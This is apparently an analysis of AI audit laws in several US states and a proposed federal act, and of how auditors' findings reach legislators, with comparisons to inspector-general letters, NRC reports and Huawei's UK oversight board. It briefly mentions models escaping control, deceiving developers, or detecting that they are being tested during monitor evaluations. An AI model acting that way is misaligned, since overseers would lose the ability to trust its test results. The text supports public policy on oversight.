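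California's AB 1405 requires the audit report to include measures to fix any deficiencies. Mondaq's summary of the law mentions no deadline for carrying them out and no retest. A developer in California doesn't have to hire an auditor, so there may never be another audit to check whether it carried out the measures.

Investors might still ask what an AI company's audits found and how it fixed the deficiencies. Mondaq advises them to do so, and to follow up on any deficiencies that remain. A company that ignored a written warning could also look bad in court if its model later hurt someone. But investors may not care about a risk that falls mainly on other people, and a lawsuit would come after the harm.

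Legislators in both states could fix much of this by requiring each audit report to list every earlier finding, its status and, if it was closed, the evidence for closing it. The hypothetical developer's entry might list "tools before testing" as open for 14 months, with a block promised but not built.

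## What lawmakers are told

Nobody would have to send that entry to a legislator. Hawaii's chief information officer must forward each outside review to the legislature within ten days of receiving it. Under the AI laws of Illinois and California, legislators instead receive mostly anonymous totals and descriptions of auditors' methods. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to tell Congress about a particular developer only if the danger became serious enough for an emergency order.

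### Illinois and California

Illinois legislators and the public can read a redacted audit on the developer's website. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy, but the General Assembly did not request one.

It asked instead for an annual report from the emergency management agency, starting by January 1, 2029. The report must include "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents, any recommended changes to the Act, and whatever else the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report doesn't have to cover the year's audits, but the agency could summarize them and name each developer, since the anonymity rule applies only to the incidents.

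The agency or the attorney general may, but need not, forward individual incident reports to legislators after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. These reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, so legislators can't get them through a public-records request.

Yearly audits at least let legislators compare one year with the next. According to Capitol News Illinois, New York's law required only one audit, when a developer became large enough to qualify.

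California's existing frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), provides for three annual reports to legislators, starting at the beginning of 2027:

- anonymous totals of critical safety incidents, from the Office of Emergency Services
- anonymous totals of warnings from developers' safety staff, from the attorney general
- advice on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, from the Department of Technology

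None of these will contain audit findings, because SB 53 doesn't require audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Anonymous totals provide little of that evidence. Suppose the state reports four incidents among five developers. The incidents could be divided among the companies in 70 ways, and legislators could not tell from the total which one occurred. They might want to investigate a company's managers if all four incidents happened there, but the whole industry might need a new rule if four companies had one each.

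Changes in the total would also be hard to interpret. A rise from four incidents to eight the next year could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 12 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and eight or more would have fallen in the second year about 19% of the time. Part of the rise could also come from companies getting better at noticing incidents.

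There are so few developers that anonymity may not protect them. Anyone who follows the news could easily identify the company behind an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The report would mainly hide the names of companies in incidents that had not been publicized, and legislators would need those names most.

California's SB 813 adds an annual report from each IVO to the legislature and the Government Operations Agency. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, the report must contain:

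- summaries of the IVO's standards and methods
- changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence
- changes to the information in its application

A legislator could learn from the report that an IVO had started taking money from an AI company's largest investor. But the IVO doesn't have to report whether any developer's safeguards are adequate, and it may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The first report is due no earlier than 12 months after the state designates the IVO.

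Earlier drafts of the law would have given legislators more information. IVOs would have had to address whether existing safeguards and evaluation resources were adequate for the risks they observed, according to the version history in CalMatters. A 2025 version also required applicants to plan how they would report societal risks found through auditing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. Legislators removed both requirements. The final law requires the agency to report what its working groups find about standards and criteria, but sets no date for doing so.

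### Congress and Virginia

The FRONTIER Act would also give Congress an annual report with anonymous incident totals, by January 1, 2028, according to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan lists three other reports:

- every emergency order that suspends or restricts a model
- a report twice a year on how the Secretary of Commerce has used that power
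- an annual report from GAO on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry

The emergency orders would be the most informative, because each must state its basis. Congress could learn from GAO's reports that developers had captured the IVOs, but GAO is required to report on the market, not on any developer's safety. The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

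Officials in the executive branch would learn far more than lawmakers. At least every six months, an IVO would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an assessment that lists any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" and the corrections it recommends. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary would receive the key findings and the IVO's judgment within 30 days of the developer receiving the assessment. If the IVO later decided that a favorable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

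Congress would not automatically receive any of these documents. Its members could read the redacted version of each assessment, which the developer would have to publish within 30 days.

Virginia's legislators asked for help deciding whether to create IVOs at all. The legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science had to consider the size of AI risks in the state, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and the cost, according to the Virginia General Assembly. Its report was due in November 2026. If the commission recommends a framework for IVOs, *Chapter 426* also requires it to examine licensing and which state agency could manage it. The report goes to the chairs of several committees, including the Senate's finance and technology committees, according to PolicyRisk. It may help them write a good audit law, but the commission doesn't have to examine any developer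 to produce it.

### Where the three late tests would go

Suppose an auditor has reported the hypothetical developer's three late cyber tests as a material deviation and rated the missing software block a material weakness.

| Regime | Who learns about the late tests, and when | What the published account may leave out | What the legislature must receive about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general, within 30 days of the developer receiving the audit report | Details that would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break other laws | Nothing |
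| California SB 53 | The attorney general, if a member of the safety staff reports them | Everything; the employee's report is exempt from public-records requests | At most, one more warning in an anonymous annual total |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The developer, if it hires an auditor | Everything; nobody has to publish the audit report | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The public, the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | The same details as in Illinois, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Nothing |
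| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The Under Secretary, with the next assessment; the public, within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Trade secrets, security details, "risk-prevention mechanisms" and personal information | Nothing, unless the danger leads to an emergency order |

The late tests would not appear in any of the incident totals either. They would not count as a critical safety incident, because no one was hurt and no model is known to have escaped control or deceived the developer.

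The FRONTIER Act's exception for "risk-prevention mechanisms" could let a developer redact the most important finding in the report, the missing block. The block would count as such a mechanism, and the developer could argue that any description of the gap would help someone exploit it.

The bill has a good safeguard against this for IVO assessments. The developer may redact only what is "reasonably necessary" and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or an opted-in state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the full report in private. But a congressional committee has no right to ask for this review.

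The review also doesn't cover the yearly compliance audits. For those audits, one clause would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication, but another gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report. The sponsors should clarify which they intend.

### Seven-day letters

Legislators don't need to receive every finding. If auditors made 20 findings a year at each of five developers, a committee that received them all would have 100 to read. If one finding in 20 got the highest severity rating and only those went to the committee, it would have five to read.

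Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, already use severity this way. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, an inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them immediately to the head of the agency. The agency head has seven calendar days to send the report, with any comments, to the relevant committees of Congress. This is called a *seven-day letter*.

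The short deadline prevents an agency from holding back bad news until it has a solution, and the right to comment lets it correct mistakes. The Act does not define "particularly serious or flagrant," so each inspector general decides what qualifies.

Inspectors general rarely send these letters, perhaps because the threat of one is enough to make an agency cooperate, or perhaps because they don't want to embarrass people they work with.

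At least two of these letters were about access to evidence. In 2013 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who also oversaw the Chemical Safety Board, sent one because the board was withholding documents. A House committee held a hearing the next year, and the board's chairman resigned in 2015, though legislators also had other complaints about him. In 2019 the inspector general's office sent a letter reporting that the EPA's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation. The head of the EPA forwarded it with the agency's side of the dispute.

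AI auditors would probably need such a letter for the same reason. A developer that refused to show its access logs would leave the auditor with nothing to rate, and the public report might contain only a sentence about limited evidence. A letter to legislators within a week would make the refusal more damaging to the developer.

For the three late tests, the letter could state the dates, the missing block and the developer's plan for fixing it. But sending the highest-rated findings to a legislature would give developers another reason to argue for lower ratings. The law could reduce that incentive by letting the auditor send a letter about any finding it considered urgent, whatever the final rating.

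### Abnormal occurrences

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports to Congress once a year on *abnormal occurrences*, which are unscheduled incidents or events that it considers significant for public health or safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires the report to give each occurrence's date, place, nature, cause and probable consequences, and any action taken to prevent it from happening again.

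This is much more useful than an anonymous total because a legislator can find out where something went wrong and ask the people responsible about the remedy.

An annual report is too slow to serve as a warning, though, because an event in the first month of the reporting year may not reach Congress in this form until more than a year later. The law therefore also requires the NRC, as far as is reasonably possible, to tell the public the date, place and nature of an occurrence within 15 days of learning about it, which leaves the annual report to serve mostly as a permanent record.

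Most recent entries have come from medicine, not nuclear power plants. A typical entry describes a patient who received the wrong dose of radiation or received it in the wrong part of the body. These mistakes are serious, but Congress can learn little from them about the chance of a reactor accident. A similar report on AI might fill up with moderate, visible harms and contain nothing about a catastrophe that had not happened yet.

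The late tests would probably not count as an abnormal occurrence if the three models had done nothing harmful. An annual AI report could include them if it covered serious control failures as well as events. If a developer builds a new model every month, legislators would also need the quick notice.

### Publishing the conclusion but not the flaw

Britain tried a different compromise with Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment to British telephone networks. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearances examined its products for weaknesses. Huawei owned the center and paid for it. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticized this as a form of self-policing, and in 2014 the government set up an oversight board.

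A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board. Its members included other officials, people from telecom companies and Huawei executives. The board reported each year to the prime minister's national security adviser and published the report, so members of Parliament could read its conclusions. The published report left out technical details that could have helped an attacker.

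The early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Huawei's involvement did not endanger national security. Accountants use "limited assurance" to describe a lighter audit, but here it was a warning. In 2019 the board reported further significant technical problems and no material progress on those from the year before.

The 2019 report was surprisingly specific about Huawei's software, noting that one product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a library of encryption code, in four different versions. When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, engineers have to find and replace every affected copy, which is much harder with 70. This detail was enough for a member of Parliament to see that Huawei's engineering was untidy, but it didn't give attackers a weakness they could exploit.

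Publication didn't make Huawei fix the problems quickly, and it is hard to tell how much the reports influenced policy. In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. It mainly cited new US sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. Still, ministers and legislators had known for two years that the board's confidence was limited.

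The board's reports on Huawei are good evidence that a security audit can publish candid findings without explaining how to attack the system. Reports on AI developers would need to reach legislators faster, because a developer may replace its models within a year, whereas Huawei's problems changed little in that time.

### For and against telling legislators more

California's legislators argued for both transparency and confidentiality in SB 53. They found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust," and that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. But they exempted incident reports, assessments of internal risks and employees' warnings from public-records requests, finding that these may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

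The security argument is strongest when a weakness has not been fixed. If a report named the research system through which an administrator could bypass the hypothetical developer's tests, anyone who stole an administrator's password would know which system to use. Dozens of legislators and their aides might read the report, and any one of them could leak it.

Even plain facts can reveal trade secrets. Competitors who read that staff gave tools to three of 12 models too early would learn that the developer built 12 models in a year. The public version could use "a quarter of the models" instead without losing anything a legislator needs.

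An engineer who expects a senator to read her words aloud at a hearing may tell an auditor as little as possible. Even if the law gives auditors a right to documents, they still depend on employees to volunteer their concerns. This is a good reason to keep interview notes and names confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold from lawmakers a finding that the auditor has confirmed from the logs.

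The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a reason to put bad findings in writing, even if a client wanted a softer report. The government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the benchmark. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer then failed to make.

Legislators need specifics because a total such as "four incidents" doesn't show which remedy to choose. If developers repeatedly break their own promises, higher penalties might help. If they keep their promises but the promises are weak, the law needs a stricter minimum. If auditors can't get the logs, they need stronger legal rights of access.

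The hypothetical finding could appear in a report in any of three forms:

1. **Complete:** "An administrator can connect any model to tools through the research system without a test record. Staff did this with three models."
2. **Safe to publish:** "Staff gave a quarter of the year's models tools before finishing their cyber tests, in one case 21 days before. The software still allows this. We rate it a material weakness. The developer has promised a fix within 30 days."
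3. **Useless:** "We identified an issue with [redacted], which the developer is addressing."

The middle version contains nearly everything a legislator would need. Most of the conflict between secrecy and accountability is therefore avoidable for a finding like this one, as long as someone other than the developer checks what the developer removes. The conflict is harder to avoid when the finding is about something dangerous in itself, such as a method that gets a model to help with a biological weapon. Even then, the report could state the severity, the date and whether the fix worked.

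### Annexes, closed briefings and expert staff

A *confidential annex* holds the details that the public version leaves out. The FRONTIER Act would allow an IVO's assessment to include one, and the Under Secretary and the US attorney general could read the full assessment on request. This keeps attack details out of public view while preserving the evidence.

Embarrassing material could end up in the annex along with the dangerous material. The public version should therefore give the number of findings in the annex and the severity of each. If a developer published two minor findings and put six material weaknesses in the annex, legislators would at least know to ask about the six. The bill requires a description of what the public version leaves out and why, but does not expressly require the number or severity of the findings.

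Legislators could ask about audit findings in a *closed briefing*, where officials explain secret material in private. A briefing can be quick, and it lets legislators ask follow-up questions. But the officials decide what to emphasize, and legislators usually can't discuss what they heard with outside experts.

After a secret briefing on a government surveillance program in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney." He felt unable to evaluate the program fully because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. The program continued, and the public learned about it from the press more than two years later.

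The same could happen in an AI briefing. A legislator might be impressed to hear that the hypothetical developer's monitor caught 90 of 100 staged attacks. A technical adviser would ask who staged them and whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

State legislators generally don't hold federal security clearances, so even a closed briefing in Springfield or Sacramento would not give them information that a developer had redacted because it was classified.

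Congress had expert staff for questions like these in its Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. GAO, which works for Congress, has broad rights to see federal agencies' records and now has its own science and technology specialists. It would be well placed to read the unredacted IVO assessments and tell a committee whether the redactions hid anything serious. The FRONTIER Act could add this review to the annual report on the IVO market at little extra cost.

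Expert staff would help less in Illinois. They could explain a published audit and suggest questions for its author, but the Act gives neither the emergency agency nor the attorney general a right to the unredacted report. Legislators would first have to require the developer to show the full report to someone who works for the state.
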